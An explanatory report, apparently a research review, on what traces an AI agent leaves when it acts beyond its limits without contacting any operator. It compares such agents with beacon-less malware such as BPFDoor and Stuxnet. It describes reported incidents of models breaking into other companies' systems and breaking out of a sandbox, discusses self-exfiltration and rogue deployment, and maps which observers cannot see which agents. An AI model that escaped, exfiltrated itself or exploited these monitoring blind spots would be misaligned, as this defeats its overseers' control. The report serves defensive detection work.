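# Observable traces of AI agents that never contact an operator

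## What a silent agent is and who could see it

A silent agent is an AI agent that acts outside the limits its developer or deployer set and sends no messages to any operator, the person or organisation that directs a program. Detecting one is a problem for intrusion detection, the part of computer security that finds unauthorised activity on machines and networks. Much of that work relies on beacons, the messages that malware on a victim's machine usually sends the attacker at intervals to report what it has found or ask for commands. Security teams look for beacons because they can record them crossing the network and because beacons often go to the same address repeatedly.

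A rogue AI agent may never send a beacon. Ordinary malware needs one because a human elsewhere makes the important decisions, but an agent can make them on the machine it occupies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect that AI-powered malware could work inside a victim's network with little or no command-and-control, the channel between malware and attacker. Their scenario still includes an attacker who may eventually want a report, whereas an agent that has escaped its developer's control may have nobody to report to. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

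### What an agent needs in order to run

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over many steps. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, and whoever holds the weights can run it. Running the model, called inference, produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The model is surrounded by more ordinary software, which *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls the orchestration layer. This software gives the model a description of the task, reads the command in the model's reply, runs it with a tool such as a command line or a browser, adds the result to the description and calls the model again. An agent that works for days also needs memory, both a record of the current session and a longer-term store of what it has accumulated across sessions.

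Each turn of this cycle requires inference, and inference requires a processor, electricity and a copy of the weights, though not necessarily on the machine where the agent acts. Because an agent needs these physical resources even when its outputs look normal, Bollinger and colleagues treat infrastructure as a separate layer of evidence from outputs.

A trace is any measurable effect of an agent running or acting, whether or not anyone records it. A signature is a pattern of traces specific enough to point to one kind of activity. A tripwire is a rule that raises an alarm when a trace crosses a set threshold, for instance when a processor stays busy all night though nobody scheduled any work. Some machines with no silent agent will set off tripwires too, and the share of these machines that set off a given tripwire is its false-alarm rate.

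A "rogue" agent is one that exceeds its limits without the knowledge, or against the wishes, of those who set them. The word doesn't imply malice. "Was this really running amok? No," the security researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent had pursued a test objective into another company's systems. An agent that a criminal deliberately runs on a private machine is a tool, not a rogue agent, and Bollinger and colleagues exclude that case from their study, though it would leave much the same traces. One expert they interviewed went further and said that nobody can detect an agent's goals, only its behaviour.

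### Degrees of silence

A silent agent sends nothing to an operator. It may still produce a lot of network traffic, and how much depends mostly on where the model runs.

A hybrid agent acts on one machine but sends each reasoning step to a model hosted elsewhere. It reports to nobody, but each step produces an encrypted request to the company that runs the model, usually after a lookup of that company's address. Malware already works this way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, a Russian state-sponsored program from 2025 that queried a language model for its attack commands as it ran. These requests are regular and go to known addresses, but they are not beacons, because the provider is not directing anything. But legitimate software sends the same requests to the same addresses. According to Bollinger and colleagues, traffic volume alone is therefore a poor signal, and only unusual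 scale or timing stands out.

A local agent runs its model on the same machine or network where it acts. It may still use the network for tasks such as reading web pages, reaching other machines or copying files, but this traffic contains no reasoning requests. Much of it would use standard web protocols and resemble ordinary browsing. Copies of a local agent might also exchange messages with one another, which would be network use but not contact with an operator.

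A local agent can also run without using the network. This is the most silent way to operate and also the most limiting, because the agent can affect only the machine it occupies and whatever people carry away from that machine. Its activity leaves no network record, though there may be an earlier record of the large download of its weights, unless someone brought them in on a disk. While it runs, its only traces are processor activity, memory contents, stored files and electricity use.

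Any of these agents can go dormant. A dormant agent performs no inference and takes no actions, so it stops producing traces of activity. Its files remain, along with whatever will restart it, such as a timer or an event-triggered rule. Dormancy hides a hybrid agent better than a local one, because the hybrid agent may leave only a small program and the credentials for a model provider's service, while the local agent must still keep a full set of weights where it can load them.

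### Who can see what

No single party sees all of these traces. The table lists what each of six observers could see while an agent is active, assuming they keep records and check them.

| Observer | What the observer can record | Hybrid agent | Local agent that uses the network | Local agent with no network use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's owner | Running programs, processor and memory use, files | The agent's program and actions, but no weights | Program, actions, weights and the load of inference | Program, actions, weights and the load of inference |
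| Network manager | Destination, size and timing of connections; usually not encrypted contents | Repeated requests to a model provider | Browsing, contact with other machines, file transfers | Nothing |
| Cloud host, if the machine is rented | Customer account, type of machine, hours of use, traffic volume | An ordinary rented machine and its traffic | A rented machine with a powerful processor, and its traffic | A rented machine with a powerful processor |
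| Model provider | Requests, replies, account and payment details | Each reasoning step, unless the customer has logging switched off | Nothing | Nothing |
| Electricity supplier | Total consumption at the meter | Very little | The added load of inference | The added load of inference |
| Outside observer | Public code, public records, reports from people affected | Only what becomes public | Only what becomes public | Almost nothing |

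The machine's owner can see the most, because no other observer can record the agent's program and actions in all three cases. But a software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that a local agent on a consumer device leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a person using the same machine, because the hardware, browser and network connection are the same. The engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended applying existing security practices for human intruders. This objection is serious for web traffic and file access. It has less force for inference, because a person reading email does not run a large model for hours, although a person doing legitimate AI work does.

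A model provider can read a hybrid agent's reasoning but can't observe a local agent. Several interviewees thought traffic to model providers was the best place to look, but this depends on agents continuing to need outside models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about agents that run an openly available model on private machines, which no model provider or cloud host can reach. They also expect the steps of an attack to be spread across several models, vendors and platforms, so that each observer would see too little to be alarmed.

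The observers in the table may also all be the same company. An AI developer can own the machines, manage the network and provide the model. If an agent goes rogue inside such a company, only the company's employees could see it, and outsiders depend on what the company finds and chooses to disclose.

### How little reaches an outsider

Bollinger and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far to work out what an outsider could detect. The AI Governance Taskforce at the research organisation Arcadia Impact published their study on 23 June 2026. The team reviewed the literature on open-source investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and governance, then held 14 semi-structured interviews with practitioners, including security engineers, people who deploy frontier models and investigators of weapons proliferation. The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, so the team could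 use what interviewees said but not identify them. Four of the interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure.

The study divides agents into four deployment configurations. When an organisation runs a cloud-hosted enterprise agent for its own use, the model provider logs the reasoning steps and the organisation logs tool use, while an outsider sees almost nothing unless someone leaves a dashboard or log file exposed. When a vendor builds an agent into a commercial product, which the study calls SaaS-embedded (software as a service), the vendor sees activity across all its clients and each client sees a filtered view of its own. With hybrid execution, the evidence is split between the machine and the network. Monitoring tools in the core of the operating system can record file access and the programs an agent starts, even if the agent alters its own logs, but only someone with privileged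 access to the machine can use these tools.

The last configuration is the fully local, self-hosted agent. It has no billing relationship with a model provider, and no third party can see what it does. The authors describe its external traces as "close to zero". They list a couple that might surface, chiefly flaws that a coding agent introduces into public software, but concede that even this short list overstates what an outsider can realistically see. Reports from people who deal with such an agent may be the only external record of its activity.

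"Close to zero" refers only to the traces that reach an outsider, and the same passage of the study mentions traces in the machine's operating system. The study derived this estimate from published descriptions of how agents work, not from measurements. Those descriptions were written mainly for people building such systems rather than for outside analysts trying to detect them. According to the study, they do not establish how many traces survive in practice or for how long. The "fully local" category also includes both agents that use the network and agents that do not, a difference that matters a lot to a network manager even if it matters little to the public.

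The paper also sorts the traces by the access an investigator needs. Open traces, such as public code repositories and databases of AI incidents, are available to anyone with standard tools. Semi-open traces require a position on a platform or a network. Closed traces require internal access, legal process or physical presence at the machine, and they are the most informative. A network manager's connection records are semi-open, while nearly everything the machine's owner can see is closed. Most of the useful evidence about a silent local agent is therefore in the closed tier, the hardest for outsiders to obtain, and one interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily.

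A small team did this work in twelve weeks and drew its interviewees from the communities that were easiest to reach. The team calls its frameworks exploratory and gives no error rates for any of the traces. It wrote before the summer of 2026, when it could still say that there was no confirmed real-world case of lost control to check against.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Reports of "rogue AI" in 2026 conflated several different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four of them. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system. Breaking out is leaving the sandbox, the enclosure in which developers test or run an agent. In a full escape, the model gets away from its developer altogether. This would usually happen through self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control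 and can then run there. In insider infiltration, the danger comes from an agent already working within an organisation.

According to Sourbut, breaking in and breaking out had both happened by October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. The clearest case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the company announced on 16 July. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to its own models days later. Models can also break in without breaking out. Several of the incidents known by early August involved models hacking companies, but only the Hugging Face attack included a breakout, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

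An agent can also escape oversight without leaving its developer's machines. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the term "rogue deployment" in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, and the evaluation group METR uses it for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessors examined whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. They judged that the agents could plausibly start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. Such a deployment could be silent in the full sense while using its developer's own processors and weights.

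There is no confirmed case of an escaped model running on its own hardware, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as malware that never contacted its operator, experiments in which models managed parts of the task of copying themselves, and agents that broke out while their developers still held the weights. An agent can also keep running without self-exfiltration. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a hybrid agent doesn't need a copy of its weights as long as it can keep buying inference from commercial providers, which it can currently do under a pseudonym.

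### The example agent

The size of most traces depends on the model and the hardware, so this report uses a specific example. The example agent uses a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 16 bits. It runs on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with 80 gigabytes of memory, and produces 5 million tokens a day.

The daily output is an illustrative figure from Bollinger and colleagues, who suggest that a highly active agent could generate more than that. Many agents would produce less. A slower agent would put less load on the processor and use less electricity, but its weights would take up the same amount of space.

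The example agent's hardware falls between two cases that the interviewees discussed. A cybersecurity director said a frontier-capable system would need at least eight to sixteen GPUs, which would be considerably harder to overlook than one. The software engineer who doubted that agents and people leave different traces called models on consumer hardware costing under five thousand dollars "really not that smart". That judgement was about cheaper machines and the models of early 2026, so it does not settle what a mid-sized model on a data-centre GPU can do. The specification also does not say how silent the agent is. With the same model on the same GPU, it could browse the web, work with no network connection or lie dormant.

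## How malware that sends no signals home has been found

Beacon detection means searching a network's connection records for machine-like regularity. Software groups the records by pairs of machines, one inside the network and one outside, and measures the time between successive connections in each pair. Suppose an office computer contacts one outside address at intervals of 58, 61, 60, 62 and 59 minutes, while an employee opens a news site at intervals of 2, 45, 3, 190 and 60 minutes. Both sets average an hour. A common way to tell them apart is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is about 0.02 for the computer's automatic contacts and 1.15 for the employee's visits.

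Flagging all regular contact would cause too many false alarms, because mail programs, clocks and update checkers also make contact on a schedule. Analysts therefore also consider how rare the destination is. Most machines in an office contact the same update server, but perhaps only one contacts an attacker's server. Message size helps too, since beacons that carry no new data tend to be about the same length, while web pages vary much more.

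All of these measures are calculated from connections. If malware sends no beacon, there are no intervals to average, and the infected machine gets no score. One example of such malware is a passive backdoor, a hidden way into a machine that does nothing until its operator makes contact. Another is malware that carries all its instructions with it. The table lists four cases in which people found malware without relying on a beacon.

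| Case | Time unseen | Who noticed | First clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Less than a day | Administrators at many sites | Resource: overloaded machines |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | About a year; an older version, more than five years | A customer in Iran and an antivirus analyst in Belarus | Malfunction: repeated reboots |
| xz backdoor, 2024 | About five weeks | A database developer | Resource: slow logins and processor use |
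| BPFDoor at SK Telecom, 2025 | About three years and four months | The company itself | Files and logs: odd entries and signs of deletion |

### Overloaded machines in 1988

Some time after 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from one Unix computer to another. Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm* that each copy collected details of hosts, networks and users, then used them to break into more machines through software flaws. The worm needed no further instructions from Morris. He had included a routine to report some infections to a computer at Berkeley, but a programming error stopped it from sending anything.

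The next morning, administrators could tell without a security tool that something was wrong, because their machines were under a huge load. Those who managed to log in saw dozens or hundreds of command interpreters running, and new ones appeared faster than anyone could kill them. Rebooting helped for only a few minutes.

Morris overloaded the machines by mistake. His worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but he made one copy in seven skip the check, apparently so that administrators could not block the worm with a decoy. The extra copies piled up. If each machine had carried a single copy that used little processor time, discovery might have taken much longer.

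Finding the cause was harder than noticing the load. Several groups analyzed the worm's code, including one at MIT that described its work in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. By then the worm had reached thousands of machines, and it disrupted normal activity for many days, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*.

### Repeated reboots at a customer's site

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran by interfering with the equipment that controlled their speed. Its developers expected some of the target machines to have no internet connection, so they built the attack instructions into the worm. Stuxnet did try to contact two web addresses whenever it found a connection, but the attack did not depend on a reply.

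In June 2010 a customer in Iran complained to VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, that its Windows computers kept crashing and rebooting. Sergey Ulasen, an analyst at the company, first suspected a faulty configuration or a conflict between programs, but changed his mind when he learned that freshly installed machines had the same problem. He and his colleagues then found a worm's hidden driver files, which carried a genuine digital signature from a hardware manufacturer. They also found that the worm spread from USB sticks through a previously unknown Windows flaw.

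The analysts found the files by investigating the malfunction. Symantec and the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner then spent several more months analysing the code to work out its purpose. The version they examined had been spreading since about June 2009. In 2013 Symantec identified an older version that had been available to analysts, unrecognised, since someone submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007.

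Stuxnet's intended effect, damage to centrifuges, was also visible. International inspectors saw Iran replacing an unusually large number of them around the beginning of 2010, but they could not tell why, and the worm showed the plant's operators normal readings while it worked. Machines break and computers reboot for many innocent reasons.

### Half a second at login

The xz backdoor was hidden in a compression library that many Linux systems include. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two releases that contained it to late February and 9 March 2024. The backdoor replaced a function that SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, uses to check a login key. Its code therefore ran when someone tried to log in, and it did not need to contact anyone.

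Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a login attempt that was bound to fail took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. On an older machine, asking the server program for its help text took about 0.5 seconds when the backdoor ran and 0.01 seconds when it did not.

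The backdoor spent most of the extra time finding the function it would replace. It searched through the symbol tables in memory, which list the names and locations of a program's functions. Freund found this by recording the processor's path through the code with the backdoor active and inactive, then looking for where the two recordings diverged.

Freund's second clue was a set of errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor's developers had assumed a memory layout that some systems didn't use, which caused errors and crashes. They tried to correct this in the March release. Freund describes the slow search as part of the backdoor's normal operation, so correcting the memory errors would not have removed the delay.

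The files containing the malicious code were found last. Most of the code was in two compressed files labelled as test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged releases. Someone reading the project's public repository would have seen nothing obviously wrong, and scanners had no signature for the code because nobody had identified it yet.

Luck played a large part in the discovery. Freund describes himself as "not a security researcher", and many people would have put up with a half-second delay. The affected releases had mostly reached only test versions of Linux distributions when he published his findings on 29 March. If the discovery had come later, far more servers could have been exposed, though more users could also have noticed the delay.

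### Traces of a passive backdoor

BPFDoor is closer to a silent agent in one respect, because it can stay on a machine for years while doing almost nothing. This passive Linux backdoor uses the Berkeley Packet Filter, a part of the operating system that selects which network packets a program reads. The filter passes on only packets that contain a particular value, and the backdoor then checks them for a password before giving the operator access. Sandfly Security's *BPFDoor* (2022) describes a 34,952-byte program that uses very little processor time, since the filter rejects most traffic before the program examines it.

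IMDA's *earth bluecrow deploys bpfdoor malware across telcos in asia*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, credits the consultancy PwC with first identifying the group behind the BPFDoor backdoor in 2021. In *BPFDoor*, the security researcher haxrob traced two samples of an early relative of the backdoor to uploads made in August 2016. As with Stuxnet, a file was available for years before anyone publicly described the malware family.

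BPFDoor left no load to notice, so investigators had to inspect running processes. Sandfly, which sells monitoring software for Linux, lists several oddities in the 2022 version:

- The program ran from temporary storage and then deleted its own file, and Linux marks such a process as having a deleted program file.
- It displayed the name of an ordinary system service, but the operating system still recorded its real name.
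- Its environment, the set of values that a process receives when it starts, was blank. A genuine service usually has some data there.
- It held a packet socket, an open channel for reading network traffic that most programs have no reason to use.

None of these depends on the operator making contact. In a later analysis, Sandfly Security showed that the backdoor set off several serious alerts while idle. It had gone unnoticed partly because many Linux machines had no monitoring of this kind. The analysis gives no false-alarm rate, but Sandfly warns that searching for packet-reading processes can produce false alarms, and haxrob had to remove legitimate system processes from the results of a similar search.

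Deleting the file was meant to hide the backdoor from scanners that read the disk. Rapid7's *unmasking the new stealthy BPFDoor variants* concludes that this "backfired", because a process running from a deleted file in temporary storage is itself suspicious. Elastic, another security company, points out that a reboot would also remove a copy held only in temporary storage, and advises anyone who finds one to assume that the attacker has other software elsewhere.

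By 2025 some of these clues had gone. In the second part of *BPFDoor*, haxrob examined samples from the breach of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, and found that they stayed on disk like ordinary programs. They still used a false name and installed a packet filter, which an administrator could list with standard tools. Elastic's file signatures from 2022 missed quite a few of the new samples but caught some, because one signature matched the instructions that calculate where a packet's contents begin.

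A backdoor that waits for a special packet must be able to read packets, but its developers could stop deleting the file without losing anything they needed. A clue that comes from a program's essential work is therefore likely to last longer than one that comes from its disguise, though it may also be less specific, since legitimate network tools read packets too.

### The SK Telecom breach

The attacker installed the first malware on SK Telecom's network on 6 August 2021. According to *Government*, an Asia Business Daily report on the official findings, BPFDoor reached the servers that authenticate subscribers that December. Investigators had originally dated the first infection to June 2022, but later revised the date to about ten months earlier.

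SK Telecom had an early chance to find BPFDoor when a server rebooted abnormally on 23 February 2022, but staff reviewed only one of six relevant logs. The science ministry concluded that the other five could have led them to the malware, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* quotes the privacy regulator's finding that the company confirmed the attacker's access to a core server that month but then failed to check for further malware.

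SK Telecom discovered the intrusion on 18 April 2025, the day the attacker took 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data covering essentially every subscriber. Trend Micro's *韓国国民の約半数に影響したSKテレコムへの侵害事例を考察* (2025), a Japanese-language review of the case, places the first warning at about 11:20 that night, when the company saw odd logs and signs of file deletion in systems that monitor billing and usage. The attacker had been in the network for more than three years without setting off an effective alarm, and was detected only when stealing the data required large-scale activity.

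The intrusion was only partly passive. Investigators found 33 types of malware, 27 of them variants of BPFDoor, and the others included general remote-control tools, so the case doesn't show that BPFDoor alone would have stayed hidden for as long. The case still shows that one of the most sensitive systems in a large company could hold a passive backdoor for years, even after a visible malfunction.

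### How long intrusions last

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean workers had obtained IT jobs at the victim company. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor often installed on network equipment that cannot run normal security software, lasted 393 days on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the medians, because a few very long cases can raise an average a lot.

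The overall median includes many attackers who want their victims to know about them. Ransomware attackers must announce themselves to demand payment, and Mandiant found that victims learned of the attack from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases. A silent agent has no such reason to reveal itself, so the espionage and BRICKSTORM figures are a better guide to how long it might go undetected, though they still come from intrusions run by humans.

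Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases. An outside party reported it in 34% and the attacker in the remaining 14%. Outsiders often learn of an intrusion by finding stolen data or gaining access to an attacker's server. With a silent agent, there may be no stolen data or server to find, though outsiders could still notice harm that it did to other systems.

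Long intrusions also outlast the records that investigators need. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. If an organisation with that policy finds a BRICKSTORM intrusion after 393 days, it has lost about the first 300 days of logs, including any record of how the attacker got in. SK Telecom's surviving logs went back only to 3 December 2024, so the ministry could not establish whether data had leaked during an earlier period of two and a half years.

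### The cases that nobody sees

Mistakes by the malware's authors led to several of these finds. The Morris worm made too many copies of itself, Stuxnet apparently crashed some of the machines it infected, and the xz backdoor was slow and caused memory errors. These cases don't show that malware authors usually make a mistake that gives them away, because the list includes only malware that someone found and would omit malware whose authors made no noticeable mistake.

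This is survivorship bias, and it also affects the statistics. Suppose defenders eventually find 60 of every 100 intrusions, with a median dwell time of 14 days among those 60. By day 14 they have found only 30 of the 100. The median for all 100 is the time by which they have found 50, which could be months later. If they only ever find 40, the full 100 have no median, because more than half are never found. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Mandiant's figures also cover only the cases that its own staff investigated.

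Some intrusions are missing from the public record because the victims did not report them. KT, another mobile operator, learned in March 2024 that malware had infected its servers and did not tell the authorities, according to a press release from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2026). In April 2025, during checks prompted by the breach at another operator, KT deleted logs from ten servers. The commission found 38 infected servers in KT's IT service network, with BPFDoor among the malware, but could not determine what had happened on them because the relevant network logs were missing. It also referred a third operator, LG Uplus, to investigators for decommissioning affected servers before the inquiry began.

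So a discovery may become public long after someone first noticed the malware. If KT had managed to conceal its case, any later study of how people find passive backdoors would have missed it. Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about an AI agent that goes rogue on their own machines.

One way to reduce the bias is to inspect every machine, including those nobody suspects. At SK Telecom, investigators made six rounds of checks across 42,605 servers and found malware on 28, or about one in 1,500. Such an inspection can find a backdoor that has caused no malfunction, but only if the inspectors know how to recognise it. It may also take several attempts. The investigators' second report, in May 2025, listed 23 infected servers, five fewer than the final count.

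### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The example agent's weights occupy 54 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of 27 billion parameters. That is about 1.5 million times the size of the BPFDoor program that Sandfly examined, a 35-kilobyte file that can pass for any of thousands of small system files. Few ordinary machines have 54 gigabytes of unexplained data.

Just as important, BPFDoor needs far less computation than a local agent. Its filter rejects a packet with at most a few dozen simple instructions, and its human operator makes the decisions elsewhere. A local agent has to compute its decisions on the machine or network it occupies. By the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter, the example agent needs about 54 billion operations to produce one token, and a single decision may take hundreds of tokens. Cryptomining malware is a closer comparison for the traces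 this computation leaves, because it also has to compute to be of any use.

A dormant local agent uses as little processor time as BPFDoor but has to store its model weights. A hybrid agent doesn't have to store them, but it has to send out its reasoning requests. Neither agent matches BPFDoor's combination of small size, low processor use and no outgoing traffic while it is active, because a person makes the decisions for BPFDoor.

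In other ways, an agent could be harder to find. Conventional malware often runs the same code on every machine, so one signature can identify many infections. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to vary their behaviour and write new code as they go, which would make signatures harder to establish and useful for less time. They warn that knowledge of such agents' signatures is "almost entirely lacking". An agent might also learn from a failed attempt and correct the kind of mistake that exposed the xz backdoor, though it could make new ones.

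Sandfly suggests that organisations look for BPFDoor by sending the backdoor's special packet to their own machines, as its operator would, and seeing which ones reply. This works only if the defenders know the right packet values for the variant they are looking for. The method has no equivalent for a rogue agent that expects no contact from an operator, because such an agent has no special packet to reply to.

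The comparison of size and computation also assumes that the agent brings its own model, which it may not need to do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that a dormant rule could sit in the memory or configuration of an AI agent that an organisation already uses. A later email or document would activate the rule, and the existing agent would supply the model, tools and permissions. Researchers have demonstrated the parts of this scenario separately, but Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of all of them occurring together.

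Mandiant has already investigated a simpler case, a program called QUIETVAULT that stole login credentials. QUIETVAULT checked infected machines for AI command-line tools and, in the case Mandiant describes, used one to search for the files it wanted. It did not need to bring its own model, because any inference took place through a tool the machine's owner had installed. A check for unfamiliar model weights would therefore find nothing, and the extra computation would be mixed in with the owner's normal use. Mandiant recommends that security teams learn what normal use of these tools looks like and watch for unusual prompts.

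## Processor and GPU activity

Modern processors and GPUs count their own activity, and a machine's owner can use these counts to look for the computation that a local agent needs. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces but do not include processor or GPU activity, because outsiders have no access to these counts. The evidence comes from research on hidden cryptomining, malware and the monitoring of AI training. It suggests that an owner could often detect a running model but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had authorised it.

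### How a model uses a chip

Running a model mostly means multiplying numbers that represent the text by the model's weights and adding up the results. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the estimate for the example agent is 54 billion operations per token. This estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention can add a lot of computation when the text is long.

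The chip must also fetch the weights from its memory. Its arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of the model at a time, so all 54 gigabytes must pass through them repeatedly. The amount of arithmetic the chip does on each pass depends on whether the model is reading or writing text.

Arithmetic limits how fast the model reads a prompt, because all the tokens are available at once and the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of them. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 0.7 seconds at the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second. Fetching the weights once, at about 2 terabytes a second, takes only 0.027 seconds.

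The model writes its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it, and each requires another pass through all the weights. The arithmetic for one token would take less than 0.0002 seconds, but fetching the weights takes 0.027 seconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A reply of 300 tokens takes at least 8 seconds, over ten times as long as reading the 4,000-token prompt.

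Engineers describe this difference with arithmetic intensity, which *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) defines as the number of operations per byte moved from memory. An A100 can perform about 156 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Writing a single text requires about one operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it, while reading the 4,000-token prompt requires about 4,000. The paper uses the same comparison to label samples from real GPU jobs as compute-bound or memory-bound.

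The example agent's 5 million tokens a day need about 2.7 × 10^17 operations, which would take 14 minutes at the A100's peak rate. But the GPU can read the full set of weights from memory only about 37 times a second, so generating the tokens one after another would take 37.5 hours. To finish within a day, the agent has to generate several texts in parallel, for instance by working on separate tasks at once, so that each pass through the weights produces one token for every text.

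| Texts written in parallel | Shortest time for 5 million tokens | Share of arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 hours | 0.6% |
| 2 | 18.8 hours | 1.3% |
| 8 | 4.7 hours | 5% |
| 32 | 1.2 hours | 21% |

Real times would be longer because the GPU also has to read a stored record of each text, and the memory left after loading the weights limits how many texts it can process together. Some software, however, speeds up writing by using a small model to predict several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The table also leaves out prompts, which could be a large part of an agent's work. If the agent read ten new tokens for each one it wrote, the reading alone would take 2.4 hours at peak speed.

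An agent could run on a machine's main processor instead of a GPU, but ordinary memory is much slower than GPU memory. At 100 gigabytes a second, it could supply the example agent's full set of weights less than twice a second, enough for about 160,000 tokens a day if the agent generates one text at a time. The operating system would show the processor as busy throughout, because it counts a core waiting for memory as working.

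Published figures for an agent's processor use can be misleading because they may leave out the model itself. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.1% to 0.31% processor use for an attacking agent with a small local model, but this covers just the agent's control program. The researchers ran the model outside the part of the system they measured, and they expect inference to dominate the load on a real victim's machine.

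### What an administrator sees

Administrators usually see GPU utilisation first, which is the share of time the GPU was running any program. It does not measure how much of the chip the program was using. While writing a single text, the example agent would show utilisation near 100% but use less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) measured two loads on an Nvidia L40S, a GPU with a power limit of 350 watts. One load multiplied large matrices continuously and the other read from memory as fast as it could. An administrator could not have told them apart by utilisation alone, which was about 100% for both, but the matrix load drew 349 watts and the memory load drew 237.

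Neither load was a language model. The experiment did include a load labelled "inference", but this was a two-layer network that paused for 40 milliseconds between batches, and its recorded utilisation was 0%. That figure is weak evidence about the utilisation of a model with billions of parameters.

An administrator could learn more from other counters. Nvidia's standard monitoring interface, NVML, also reports memory activity, memory in use, clock speeds, temperature and data transfers between the GPU and the rest of the machine. More detailed tools report the activity of the tensor cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic. While the example agent writes, these tools should show heavy memory traffic and little tensor-core activity. When it reads a long prompt, tensor-core activity should jump for a second or so. This pattern is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a measurement,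 and any other program running the same model would produce it.

### Finding hidden cryptominers

The closest case researchers have tested is covert cryptomining, in which an intruder uses someone else's machine to earn cryptocurrency. Mining software repeats the same calculation, which makes some hardware events, such as failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory, much more frequent than others.

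Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, used hardware performance counters (HPCs), small registers that count events in a processor. On each of two laptops, they recorded software mining 11 currencies, as well as 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, a game, film playback and scientific simulation. They took 50 samples of each activity, or 1,100 per laptop. Each sample lasted 30 seconds and covered 28 kinds of event, each read ten times a second.

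They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 90% of the samples and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with different splits. Its accuracy was 100% on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and five-second samples worked nearly as well as longer ones. The classifier was also at least 99.7% accurate on Bitcoin miners whose code was not in the training data. This makes sense because every program that mines a given currency has to perform the same core calculation.

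The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate. On the laptop with perfect accuracy, the ten rounds included 550 tests of innocent samples and produced no false alarms. A true rate of up to about 0.5% could still produce that result by chance. At 0.5%, a monitor that checked a machine every 30 seconds would raise about 15 false alarms a day. The uncertainty is larger than this because the ten rounds drew on the same set of samples.

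The test conditions also made detection easier. Gangwal and colleagues recorded each program separately, left out its start-up phase and restarted the laptop between samples. Signatures from one processor worked on another laptop with the same processor model but not on a different model. The method also relies on the assumption that criminals want to mine as fast as possible, because slowing down costs them money. An agent's computing load depends on its tasks, and it may have no reason to keep a processor fully loaded.

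They did not test mining on GPUs, though they expected their approach to work there. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) proposes a detector for Windows machines that measures how far GPU load deviates from its average, along with several other metrics. Mining tends to load a GPU more steadily than games and most office work do.

Benda and colleagues also ran a stand-in for a GPU miner. It drew 87 watts with a recorded utilisation of 0% and high clock speeds, a combination they consider characteristic of mining. But the stand-in used the same matrix multiplication as their training load, which drew four times as much power at nearly full utilisation. The reason for this difference is unclear, and the paper reports no error rates, so the result is weak evidence about real miners.

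### The case against hardware counters

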